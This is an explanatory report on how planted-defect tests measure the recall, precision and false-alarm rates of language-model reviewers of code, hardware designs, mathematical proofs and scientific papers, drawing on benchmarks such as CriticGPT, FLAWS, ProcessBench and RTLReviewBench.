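# Measuring precision and recall of language-model reviewers with planted defects

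## What a test with planted defects measures

A planted-defect test measures how well a language-model reviewer finds errors. The reviewer is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, asked to look for defects in work such as a computer program, a chain of mathematical reasoning or a scientific paper. The experimenter puts known errors into some pieces of work, leaves others alone, gives the reviewer both, and counts how many of the errors it reports and how often it objects to sound work. People already depend on such reviews. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) reports that hardware teams increasingly ask language models to check chip designs, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) reports that model-based review of scientific papers reached production scale in 2026.

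Without planted defects, it is hard to count what a reviewer missed or got wrong. Suppose a reviewer returns ten comments on a program, and a programmer confirms six of them. Those six may be all the defects in the program or a tenth of them, so nobody can say how many the reviewer missed. The other four comments are also hard to judge, because any of them may be wrong or may describe a real defect that the programmer failed to recognise.

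A planted defect is an error that the experimenter put into the work on purpose, so its location and nature are known. If the experimenter plants eight defects and the reviewer's comments describe six of them, the detection rate is six out of eight. To count false alarms, the experimenter adds clean controls, pieces of work with no planted defect. A complaint about a clean control is suspect, though not always false, because real code and papers also contain natural defects, which people and models introduce by accident. For the same reason, the test gives a detection rate for planted defects only. That rate carries over to natural defects if the two kinds are about equally hard to find, which has to be tested separately.

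### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

In the simplest design the reviewer gives one verdict on each piece of work. It can flag a defective item (a hit), pass a defective item (a miss), flag a sound item (a false alarm) or pass a sound item (a correct pass).

A study of trading strategies supplies real counts. Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, gave models a set of backtests, which are simulations of how a strategy would have performed on past prices. Half contained a methodological flaw, such as a trading signal that uses tomorrow's price. Each flawed backtest had a clean twin that differed in one detail of method, an arrangement known as a matched pair. The model DeepSeek V4 Flash, reading the backtests as code and with no list of flaws to look for, produced these results:

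| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed backtest | 35 hits | 13 misses | 48 |
| Clean control | 45 false alarms | 3 correct passes | 48 |
| Total | 80 | 16 | 96 |

Five measures follow from the table.

- Recall is the share of defective items that the reviewer flags: hits ÷ (hits + misses), or 35/48 = 72.9%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of clean items that the reviewer flags: false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct passes), or 45/48 = 93.75%.
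- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: hits ÷ (hits + false alarms), or 35/80 = 43.75%. The remaining 56.25% is the false discovery proportion.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). In counts it equals 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses), or 70/128 = 54.7%.
- The base rate is the share of items in the set that are defective: 48/96 = 50%.

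This reviewer flagged nearly three in four flawed backtests, a recall that looks passable on its own. But it flagged an even larger share of the clean ones, so a flag was, if anything, slight evidence that a backtest was sound. Ulesov and colleagues trace many of the false alarms to safeguards in the clean versions, where the model reported data leakage in lines written to prevent it.

F1 gives little protection against indiscriminate flagging. A reviewer that flagged all 96 backtests without reading them would have perfect recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of 66.7%, which is higher than the 54.7% DeepSeek scored after reading them. F1 also leaves out clean backtests that the reviewer correctly passes. Precision depends on results for both flawed and clean backtests, so it shifts with the base rate even when the reviewer's behaviour stays the same. Recall uses only the flawed backtests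 and the false-positive rate only the clean ones, and together they describe the reviewer more fully than either does alone. When Ulesov and colleagues told four models what flaws to look for and warned them that clean backtests were common, three caught all 48 flawed backtests, but they flagged 0, 8 and 38 of the 48 clean ones.

### Verdicts and comments

The counts above are at item level, with one verdict for each piece of work. Most real reviews are lists of comments, and an experimenter can instead score each comment separately, at comment level. The two scores can differ widely for the same reviewer, because a reviewer can reject a defective item for a reason unrelated to the defect. Mahmud tested 12 models on modules written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and then had other models check whether each correct "buggy" verdict came with a correct explanation. Llama 3.3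 70B called 74% of the buggy modules buggy but identified the actual bug in only 41% of them. It also rejected 41% of the correct modules, so it would probably have rejected some of the buggy ones even without their bugs. Llama was the extreme case. Across all the models, 94% of the correct "buggy" verdicts cited the real defect.

At comment level, recall is the share of known defects that at least one comment describes, and precision is the share of comments that describe a known defect. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) use these definitions in *CR-Bench* on 174 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase), each with one known defect that developers later had to fix. These defects occurred naturally, so the set helps show why one might plant defects instead. In a single pass, GPT-5.2 found 27.0% of the defects with a precision of 3.56%, which works out to 47 hits in about 1,320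 comments. However, the model that scored the comments classed 84% of them as either hits or technically sound suggestions about something else. Much of the shortfall in precision comes from the answer key, which Pereira and colleagues concede may not list every defect. A comment about a second, unlisted bug lowers precision just as a hallucination does.

Comment-level scoring also has no correct passes, because no one can count the false comments a reviewer didn't make, so the false-positive rate needs a substitute. One can still measure the share of clean items that drew any complaint, but a model told to write a referee report will nearly always complain about something. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in 30 recent preprints and kept a clean copy of each. Their "false-positive rate" is the share of flags on clean copies that were false, and it is below 10% for most of the systems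 they tested. A reviewer could object to every clean paper and still score below 10%, as long as more than 90% of its objections were justified.

### Adversarial framing

Adversarial framing means instructions that cast the reviewer as a sceptic, an opponent or someone who must find faults, such as "Assume that this proof contains an error" or "you are a hostile referee". People write such prompts hoping that a suspicious reviewer will miss fewer defects, but the reviewer may just report more problems without finding more of the real defects.

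Suppose a reviewer given a neutral prompt flags 60 of 100 defective items and 10 of 100 clean ones. If an adversarial prompt raises the first number to 80 and leaves the second at 10, the reviewer has become better at telling defective work from sound work. If the numbers become 80 and 40, it has caught 20 more defects but raised 30 more false alarms, and it may only have lowered its threshold for flagging. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study perception, names the two things that can change. Sensitivity (d') is how well the reviewer separates defective from sound work, regardless of its threshold. The criterion (c) is how much evidence it requires before it flags an item, so a lower value means it flags more readily.

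*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies this distinction to models that check other models' work. It showed the checking models a record of the steps behind the work rather than a hostile instruction. Detection held steady but the criterion moved, and the extra rejections fell on correct work, which is the pattern to watch for. The remedy is a more capable model if sensitivity is poor, and recalibration if the criterion is misplaced. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) notes that a fall in false alarms can likewise come from better discrimination or just from reluctance to flag, so its experiments run every condition on both correct and incorrect reasoning.

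The *CR-Bench* results show how hard such a test can be to interpret without clean controls. Pereira and colleagues compared a single-pass reviewer with one that was told to go back over its own review and look for bugs it had missed. For GPT-5.2, the second pass raised recall from 27.0% to 32.8% and precision from 3.56% to 5.10%. These gains suggest better detection, but the share of comments that were wrong, irrelevant or trivial also doubled, from about 16% to 34%. For the smaller GPT-5-mini, recall rose from 18.4% to 27.6%, while precision slipped and the share of wrong, irrelevant or trivial comments passed one half. Because the second reviewer also had an extra pass over the code, these changes cannot be attributed to the instruction alone. Every pull request in the set contains a defect, so the experiment doesn't show how the same instruction would affect reviews of sound code.

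Some authors use "adversarial" for nearly the reverse arrangement. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), adversarial agents try to refute other agents' defect reports and eliminate those that do not hold up. This tends to reduce the number of flags and is meant to improve precision. The experiments do not measure recall.

### Names that change meaning between papers

This report treats the defect as the positive class, so a positive is a flag and a true positive is a hit. Many papers do the reverse, usually because their focus is the work that passes the check. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, label correct code 1 and buggy code 0, so the "high false negative rate" they report means that models often reject correct code. A reader used to defect detection would take it to mean missed bugs. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) treats valid solutions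 as positive because its aim is to lose as few of them as possible before an expert looks. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the critic gives a positive when it agrees with an answer, so a "false positive" means it endorsed a wrong answer.

Most of these terms convert by swapping labels, but precision does not. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) defines it as the share of accepted solutions that are correct, which suits a system that keeps generating answers until the checker accepts one. In the backtest, 3 of the 16 items passed were correct, so precision by this definition is 18.75%. With the defect as the positive class, it is 43.75%. Converting one figure to the other requires the underlying counts.

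FAR is the easiest abbreviation to misread because it has different meanings in three papers. Mahmud uses it for the false acceptance rate, the share of buggy modules that a reviewer lets through. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, use it for a false alarm rate, the share of comments that are irrelevant or wrong. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* also uses it for a false-alarm rate, but with the correct work as the denominator instead of the comments. If we treat each flag in the backtest as one comment, the three definitions give 27.1%, 56.25% and 93.75%, respectively.

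| Work | Term in the work | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen | false negative; false positive | false alarm; miss |
| *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* | true negative rate; false negative rate | recall; false-positive rate |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | false positive; false negative | miss; false alarm |
| *When Does Verification Pay Off?* | precision | correct passes ÷ all passes |
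| Mahmud | FAR; FRR (false rejection rate) | one minus recall; false-positive rate |
| Lu and colleagues | FAR | false discovery proportion |
| *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* | FAR | false-positive rate |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | false-positive rate | false discovery proportion, on clean copies only |

### Origins

Software engineers planted errors long before language models existed. In the early 1970s Harlan Mills of IBM proposed adding known errors to a program before testing it, then using the share that testers found to estimate how many native errors remained. If they find 8 of 10 planted errors and 20 native ones, the program probably began with about 25 native errors. Mutation testing, which Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward described in 1978, uses planted errors to evaluate the tests themselves. A tool makes one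 small change to a program, such as turning a plus into a minus, and the change counts as detected if any test fails. In the 2020s researchers applied the method to critics of model output. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, including some that people had made deliberately misleading (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT to criticise code, partly on bugs that people had inserted.

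*A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 99 papers from 2015 to 2025. Earlier work on generating or recommending review comments mostly tested whether a system could reproduce or retrieve what a human reviewer had written. One common score was BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text. BLEU is a poor measure of whether a comment is right. For example, "this loop runs once too often" and "off-by-one error in the bound" describe the same bug but share almost no words. More recent datasets in the survey score precision and recall, or false alarms against a known fault. BLEU is still common, however, and at least seven of the twelve comment-generation datasets that the survey lists for the period of large language models use it.

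Results from Lu and colleagues suggest that the older scores could hide a poor ability to find faults. They traced 45 code changes that had caused real losses at a company and ran four earlier review models on them, all trained on code-review data. None of the four identified the fault in more than one change. Their own system, built on general-purpose language models, found the fault in 19 in its most sensitive configuration, with a false alarm rate of 91%.

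Studies of models that review papers are similarly split. Zubeldia and colleagues find that most either compare a model's review with human reviews or plant errors and check whether the model reports them. They also find that few of the studies that plant errors check for false alarms on clean papers.

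## How defects are planted and checked

A planted-defect test counts a miss whenever the reviewer fails to report the defect. The miss count is fair only if the edit made the work wrong, and the false-alarm count is fair only if the rest of the work was right. Building such a test carefully takes six steps.

1. Choose source work that is sound.
2. Edit it so that it contains a defect.
3. Record where the defect is and what is wrong, so that a judge can later tell whether a comment describes it. Some experimenters also record how serious it is.
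4. Confirm that the edit created a real defect. Swapping one valid method for another changes a paper without making it wrong.
5. Confirm that nothing gives the edit away, such as a change of style or a sentence elsewhere that flatly contradicts the new one.
6. Confirm that the rest of the work is sound, or add its other defects to the list.

Experimenters get defects in four main ways. They pay people to tamper with a model's output, have a model insert errors, inject defects into code that a project has already accepted, or collect work that is already flawed and ask experts to mark the errors. The last method doesn't plant anything, but it also needs an answer key.

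### Sound source work

Approval by one reviewer is weak evidence that a piece of work is sound. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of OpenAI's code critic, CriticGPT, on ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people reread the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters without a critique marked down only 6% of the "flawless" answers as severely. The difference is not an exact measure of hidden errors, because CriticGPT picked which answers people reread and a persuasive critique can mislead a rater. Still, an experimenter who used such answers as clean controls would probably count some correct complaints as false alarms.

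*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) started from 623 papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Peer review offers some protection against errors already in the papers, but accepted papers can still be wrong, and a reviewer that reported an existing error instead of the planted one would lose marks for a correct finding. *FLAWS* also used only papers that first appeared after January 2025, so that the models under test were unlikely to have seen the originals in training. A model that remembers the original might notice an altered passage without understanding why it is wrong.

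### People tampering with a model's code

To train and test CriticGPT, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors, who typically had about five years of Python experience, then described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. In one example from McAleese and colleagues, the original function returned a list of *n* separate empty lists. The edited version returned a list of *n* references to the same empty list, so a change to one would appear in all of them.

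The contractors were also supposed to check that each bug was hard to find by running an existing critic on the edited code three times and keeping the bug only if the critic missed it at least once. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but McAleese and colleagues report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the critics and the research team. Because the rule favors bugs that a critic has already missed, detection rates on this set are probably lower than they would be for bugs written without it.

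To check whether tampering left giveaways, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell tampered code from untampered code. If the contractors had left an obvious trace, even a small classifier should have learned to spot it. Small classifiers did poorly, and accuracy improved smoothly with model size. This is good evidence against obvious giveaways but not against subtle ones. A large classifier may succeed either by finding the bug or by picking up on the contractors' habits. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time, so they can't have depended only on cues the classifier had learned.

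The main measure was critique-bug inclusion, which is whether a critique describes the known bug. Contractors read the bug's description and rated each critique from 1 (definitely missed) to 7 (definitely included). This is a form of recall, because the rating does not depend on the rest of the critique. Contractors answered separate questions about nitpicks and invented bugs. They agreed with one another far more on whether a critique included the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained an invented one, presumably because the description gave them something definite to look for.

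Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than human contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. Contractors who compared critiques without knowing their source preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues also used natural bugs from ChatGPT's answers, which were included only if an earlier rater had caught them. On these bugs, CriticGPT beat the human critiques in only 63% of comparisons, which may be partly because the natural bugs were less severe and easier for people to find.

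CriticGPT also beat ChatGPT in 63% of comparisons on natural bugs. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) attributes this partly to fewer nitpicks and invented problems. But training on planted bugs taught CriticGPT to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among them, and its critiques of natural bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues partly made up for this with Force Sampling Beam Search, a search procedure that controls how many problems a critique reports.

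The procedure forces the critic to quote a piece of the code and comment on it. The critic writes four versions, and a reward model, trained to predict which critiques contractors prefer, scores them. The best two go forward. The critic then has to add another quotation and comment to each, again in four versions, and the process runs for four rounds. From the resulting 28 critiques, the program picks the one with the highest value of

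reward score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

A higher modifier favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more nitpicks and invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which produced critiques with averages of two, three, four and five quoted passages. Because the user's choice of modifier changes the same trained critic's recall, a recall figure means little without the matching rate of invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues do not know which setting is best for training other models. They found that contractors working with CriticGPT produced fewer invented problems than the model alone at a similar level of comprehensiveness.

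### Models inserting errors into papers

Planting a subtle error in a research paper takes expertise, and paying experts to plant hundreds is expensive. Xi and colleagues instead used two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Each model listed a paper's main claims and then, for each claim, rewrote one or more passages to undermine it. One paper claimed that colluding reviewers could often get assigned to one another's papers by bidding for them. In the original formula, a bid doubled a reviewer's match score for a paper. Gemini changed the formula so that a bid added only 0.1, which would often be too little to win the assignment.

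The model returned the original text, the altered text and an explanation of the error. A fresh copy of the model then listed other passages that the error affected, and a reviewer could earn a hit by quoting any of them. Most of the candidate errors never reached the benchmark:

| Errors remaining | Inserted by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Inserted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| After a validity check | 4,008 | 9,105 |
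| After the model rejected those it judged too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| After removing edits that did not match the source text | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| After removing those the model could find itself | 1,560 | 632 |
| In papers that compiled | 1,287 | 468 |
| After sampling one per paper | 448 | 265 |

The final 713 paper-error pairs include some edits that are not errors. A model checked whether the altered text openly announced a mistake or merely pointed out a limitation that the paper already had, and this check removed fewer than 1% of candidates. Human annotators rejected more, accepting 53 of 59 Gemini errors and 57 of 59 GPT-5 errors. The rejected edits restated an assumption, reframed a simplification or pointed out an existing limitation, which the model's check was supposed to catch. If the same rates hold throughout, about 55 of the 713 errors are not real, and a reviewer that found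 every real error would score about 92%.

The difficulty filters had a much larger effect. GPT-5 rejected about four-fifths of its own errors as too easy. Xi and colleagues then had each model search for its own remaining errors and dropped the ones it found. As with OpenAI's three-attempt rule, the errors that remain are ones a model has already missed, which lowers detection rates. Even so, in the final test GPT-5 found 30.9% of the errors it had inserted and previously missed, and 44.0% of those Gemini had inserted. In that test it read a PDF instead of the LaTeX source, and the scoring rule was more lenient.

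Xi and colleagues asked five models to return up to ten suspect passages from each paper, ranked by importance. The table gives the share of papers for which those passages included the planted error.

| Model | First passage only | Top three | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
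| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

Much of GPT-5's lead in the last column comes from its longer lists. It typically returned nine passages, while Gemini returned four. When only the top three passages are counted, the two models are only 3.5 points apart. The set has no clean controls, so these figures are detection rates only.

### Injecting defects into merged pull requests

Accepted code has usually been tested harder than an accepted paper, because people go on to run it. Qodo's *How we built a real-world benchmark for AI code review* describes a set of 100 pull requests chosen on this basis. Qodo sells an AI code reviewer, and its own product came first on the benchmark. It chose pull requests that open-source projects had merged and had not reverted or promptly fixed. Each one changed at least three files and between 50 and 15,000 lines.

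Qodo wrote down each project's coding rules and checked that the chosen pull requests followed them. A language model then altered the code to break some of the rules without changing what the program did. After that, Qodo injected one to three functional bugs, such as a race condition (a fault that depends on the order in which operations run) or a failure to release memory.

Finally, Qodo checked every altered pull request again and added any natural issues it found to the answer key, for a total of 580 issues. This should reduce the problem seen in *CR-Bench*, where real but unlisted bugs counted against precision. But the key still reflects one company's view of what deserves a comment, and anything else a rival tool reports counts as a false positive.

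Qodo injected at most three functional bugs into each pull request, so at least 280 of the 580 issues must be rule violations or natural issues. A tool that looks mainly for bugs will therefore miss a large share of the issues, even though Qodo put the rules in a file that every tool could read.

Qodo reports an F1 of 60.1% for its own reviewer, ahead of seven competitors, several of which had very high precision and very low recall. It argues that recall matters more because users can raise precision afterwards by filtering the comments, though a filter will also remove some correct ones. Qodo has published the benchmark and the tools' reviews, so outsiders can at least rescore the reviews.

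### Collecting and labelling flawed solutions

An experimenter can avoid artificial errors by collecting work that models got wrong on their own. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, written by twelve open models. The reviewer has to name the first wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. *ProcessBench* tests only for the first error because later steps may follow validly from a false result, and it is debatable whether to call those steps wrong.

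Three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics, who had the reference answer, labelled each solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and then a fifth expert until three gave the same label. They discarded solutions that never reached three matching labels, about 30% of the total. Solutions with subtle errors were probably the most likely to be discarded. In the hardest problem set, the first three experts agreed on 80.1% of the solutions eventually labelled correct but only 47.8% of those labelled flawed. A consensus rule may therefore leave defects that are unusually easy for people, unlike the difficulty filters in FLAWS, which leave defects that are unusually hard for models.

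Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, but a solution can reach the right answer through a bad step. On harder problems this happened more often, and the base rate rose with it:

| Problem set | Flawed | Correct | Base rate | Flawed despite a right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 207 | 193 | 51.8% | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 594 | 406 | 59.4% | 18.8% |
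| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad) | 759 | 241 | 75.9% | 51.8% |

Ordinary F1 would be hard to compare across these sets, because precision depends on the base rate. Zheng and colleagues use a different score, which they also call F1:

2 × *E* × *C* ÷ (*E* + *C*).

Here *E* is the share of flawed solutions in which the reviewer names the correct first error, and *C* is the share of correct solutions that it passes. With the defect as the positive class, *E* is recall that also requires the right location, and *C* is one minus the false-positive rate. Neither depends on the base rate. A reviewer that flags every solution, or none, scores zero. The backtest reviewer in the previous section flagged 72.9% of flawed backtests and passed 6.25% of clean ones. Ignoring location, it would get 11.5% on this score, compared with an ordinary F1 of 54.7%.

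OpenAI's o1-mini, the best model in 2024, averaged 87.9 across the four sets. GPT-4o averaged 61.9, scoring 79.2 on grade-school problems and 53.5 on Omni-MATH. Researchers still use the benchmark and its score, including in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). *LSR-Ben* (2026) applies the first-error task to logical and scientific reasoning, and *AgentProcessBench* (2026) labels each step taken by models that use tools.

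*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor built from 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent Olympiad-level problems. Pandit and colleagues planted no errors because they thought injected errors might not resemble the ones that models make naturally. Labelling took more than 500 hours, and the experts marked 780 of the 1,860 steps as wrong. Pandit and colleagues call the score "balanced F1" to avoid confusion with the usual F1. They treat correct work as the positive class, so their true negative rate is what this report calls recall, but the score is the same whichever class is positive.

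Llama 3.3 70B averaged 58.0 on ProcessBench but scored 2.5 on the same first-error task in Hard2Verify. Its balanced accuracy, the plain average of *E* and *C*, was 49.4%, which looks like random guessing. Together, the two Hard2Verify figures imply that it passed about 98% of the correct solutions and located the error in about 1% of the flawed ones. Other weak reviewers also accepted nearly everything. GPT-5 did best, at 69.7.

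### Omissions

A defect can also be something that a paper leaves out. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, drawing on a list of 62 error types. The models found almost all the errors in the first version of the test, so Litvak made it harder, partly by deleting text, such as a sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

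On the harder version, the best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Rerunning the same model found no new errors, so the gain from pooling came from differences between systems. The other seven errors were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the disclosures about preregistration (publishing the plan of a study in advance) and the statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions, and none of the systems' reviews mentioned that some might be unreported.

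These figures measure only recall. The eleven configurations in Litvak's main results made 3,641 comments in total, about 364 per paper, and nobody checked how many of the comments that matched no planted error were correct. Combining the systems' comments also combines their false alarms. Litvak spot-checked the planted errors instead of verifying all 100, and used a language model to match comments to errors. The seven misses show that the hardest errors were omissions, but not how often systems miss omissions in general, because the paper does not report recall separately for deletions and alterations.

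There is good reason to expect deletions to be harder to catch, though. A reviewer can check a false statement against the arithmetic, other passages or its own knowledge. After a deletion, everything that remains may be true, so the reviewer has to recognize that something a complete paper would contain is missing. Litvak points to *AbsenceBench* (2025), in which models do badly at identifying what was removed from a document, even though they are given both the original and the shortened version.

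Pandit and colleagues saw a similar weakness with natural errors. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a relatively strong open model, repeatedly accepted incomplete arguments. It accepted a proof by cases that omitted a case and a general claim that the solution had proved for only one input.

Omissions are also harder to classify as defects. Many honest studies have no preregistration to disclose, so a psychology paper without a preregistration statement looks like many sound ones. A reviewer that flagged every omission would catch more of Litvak's deletions but would also raise many more false alarms.

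Most injectors rarely produce deletions because of how they define and score defects. Xi and colleagues asked their models for an altered passage "almost identical to the original" and required that a reader be able to identify the error from the text alone. The reviewer earns credit by quoting the affected text, which isn't possible if that text was deleted. Qodo gives credit only for a comment on the right file and line, a rule that is hard to apply when the fault is a missing line. Tools that change one operator at a time leave the rest of the program in place. Deletions are also harder to validate, since someone has to show that the missing text was necessary and that no other passage supplies it.

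To include deletions, an experimenter has to record what the edit removed and credit the reviewer for asking for it, whichever part of the work the comment refers to. A benchmark without deletions mostly measures recall for false statements, and it may overstate how well a reviewer would do on a paper whose main fault is an omission.

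## Whether planted defects are as hard to find as natural ones

If natural defects are harder to find than planted ones, a planted-defect test overstates how many errors a reviewer will catch in practice. The best-controlled comparison comes from chip design, where Mahmud gave reviewers natural and planted bugs in the same 42 designs. The reviewers missed natural bugs about three times as often as planted ones, though they missed few of either kind. A comparison based on pull requests shows a far larger gap, but almost everything else about the test also differed between the natural and planted bugs.

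### RTLReviewBench

Mahmud's benchmark, RTLReviewBench, contains 114 pairs of Verilog modules. The two modules in a pair share a specification and have the same inputs and outputs, but one works and the other has a bug. Of the bugs, 97 are natural ones that Qwen2.5-Coder models introduced while trying to write a working module, and engineers planted the other 17 by hand. Mahmud ran every module through a simulator and kept a pair only if the correct module passed its tests and the buggy one failed.

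The reviewer reads the specification and one of the two modules, then answers "correct", "buggy" or "abstain" with a short reason. It cannot run the module. Mahmud tested 12 reviewers, counting Claude Haiku 5.5 with and without extended thinking as two. The last column gives the share of all buggy modules that the reviewer flagged for the right reason.

| Reviewer | Buggy modules passed | Correct modules flagged | Bugs correctly explained |
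|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (thinking) | 2.6% | 1.8% | 96.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 97.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% | 96.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.8% | 14.9% | 93.9% |
| o4-mini | 2.6% | 15.8% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 92.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 38.6% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% | 53.5% | 90.4% |
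| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 41.2% |

The reviewers gave 1,368 verdicts on correct modules and 1,368 on buggy ones. They rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times, with Llama responsible for 30 of the misses. The other eleven reviewers each missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, so their recall is similar, but their false-positive rates range from 1.8% to 58.8%. Without the correct modules as controls, GPT-4.1 would have ranked slightly above Claude Haiku 5.5.

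Mahmud read the false rejections and found that in many of them the reviewer had misapplied Verilog's rules, such as those for how many bits an expression keeps. In others, the reviewer had invented requirements that were not in the specification or objected to legal syntax. All 12 reviewers rejected one of the modules counted as correct, with good reason. The specification required a 1 in one case where the reference circuit gives a 0, and the tests had not caught the mismatch.

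Two models judged the reason given for each of the 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts, a third settled disagreements, and a person checked every reason that the judges called false. Llama's score fell the most, as the first section described. Among the others, the largest drop was GPT-4.1's, from 98% to 90%. A reviewer can therefore reject most correct code and still find the real bugs.

Accuracy also depended on the order of the answer. By default, reviewers gave the verdict before the reason. When Mahmud had them trace the circuit's behaviour before giving the verdict, accuracy rose by 11 to 16 points for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4. Changing only the order raised accuracy for these three by about 8 points on average. Telling them to trace the circuit did not help if they still gave the verdict first.

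For GPT-4.1 mini, most of the improvement came from a higher threshold for reporting bugs. Its false-positive rate fell from 53.5% to 18.4%, but its miss rate rose from 2.6% to 14.0%. The sensitivity (d') implied by those rates rose only slightly, from about 1.9 to 2.0. Gemma 4 got better at telling correct modules from buggy ones. Its false-positive rate fell from 38.6% to 15.8% with no extra misses, which raised d' from about 2.1 to 2.8.

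Sampling the same model five times and taking a majority vote did not help, because all five answers agreed on 93–94% of the modules. A vote among three models from different companies did about as well as the best single reviewer. Most models did better when they saw both modules in a pair and had to choose the correct one, but Llama changed its choice on 20 of the 114 pairs when the order was reversed. In ordinary review, though, there is no correct version to compare with.

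### Natural and planted bugs in the same designs

For 42 of the designs that have a natural bug, Mahmud also had a mutant, a copy of the correct module with one small change, such as a different operator. The specification and the clean control are the same in both cases, so only the bug differs. Across the 12 reviewers, the results were:

| | Natural bugs | Mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs missed | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
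| Correct modules rejected | 22.0% | 20.6% |

The correct modules are identical in the two columns, so the small difference in the bottom row reflects variation between runs. The difference in the top row is larger and fairly consistent. Ten of the 12 reviewers missed more natural bugs than mutants, GPT-4.1 missed one of each, and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one mutant and no natural bugs.

Mahmud reports that the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the test treats the 504 pairs of verdicts as independent. They come from 12 reviewers judging the same 42 natural bugs, so a few hard bugs could account for many of the misses. The reviewers also caught nearly all the defects (recall was 94.4% against 98.2%), which leaves little room for a gap to show. The gap could be quite different on harder designs or on designs longer than these modules, which have at most 134 lines.

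Mahmud suggests that a mutant is easier to spot than a natural bug because one visible token is wrong, while a natural bug is in code that a model wrote to look right. A mutation changes one part of a coherent module, so the altered operator may not fit the lines around it, and a reviewer might notice this without working out what the circuit does. But when a model misreads a specification, it may write the whole module to fit the misreading. The code is then internally consistent, and only a careful comparison with the specification will reveal the bug.

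One of the natural bugs fits this description. The specification required all stored values to change on the rising edge of the clock, but the module also reset them as soon as a reset signal arrived. Many sound circuits reset this way, so the code looks normal. This was the only bug that Gemini 3.1 Pro missed in the main test. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 flagged the module but wrongly identified a legal piece of syntax as the bug and did not mention the reset.

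The miss rate also varied with the type of mutation. In the full set of 50 mutants, six of the ten misses involved swapping the two outcomes of a conditional expression. Reviewers missed 5.0% of these swaps, close to the rate for natural bugs, and 0.8% of the other mutants. This difference is consistent with Mahmud's explanation, since a swap leaves every name and operator unchanged, but only ten designs had one. The audit of explanations did not cover the mutants, so reviewers may also have flagged some of them for the wrong reason.

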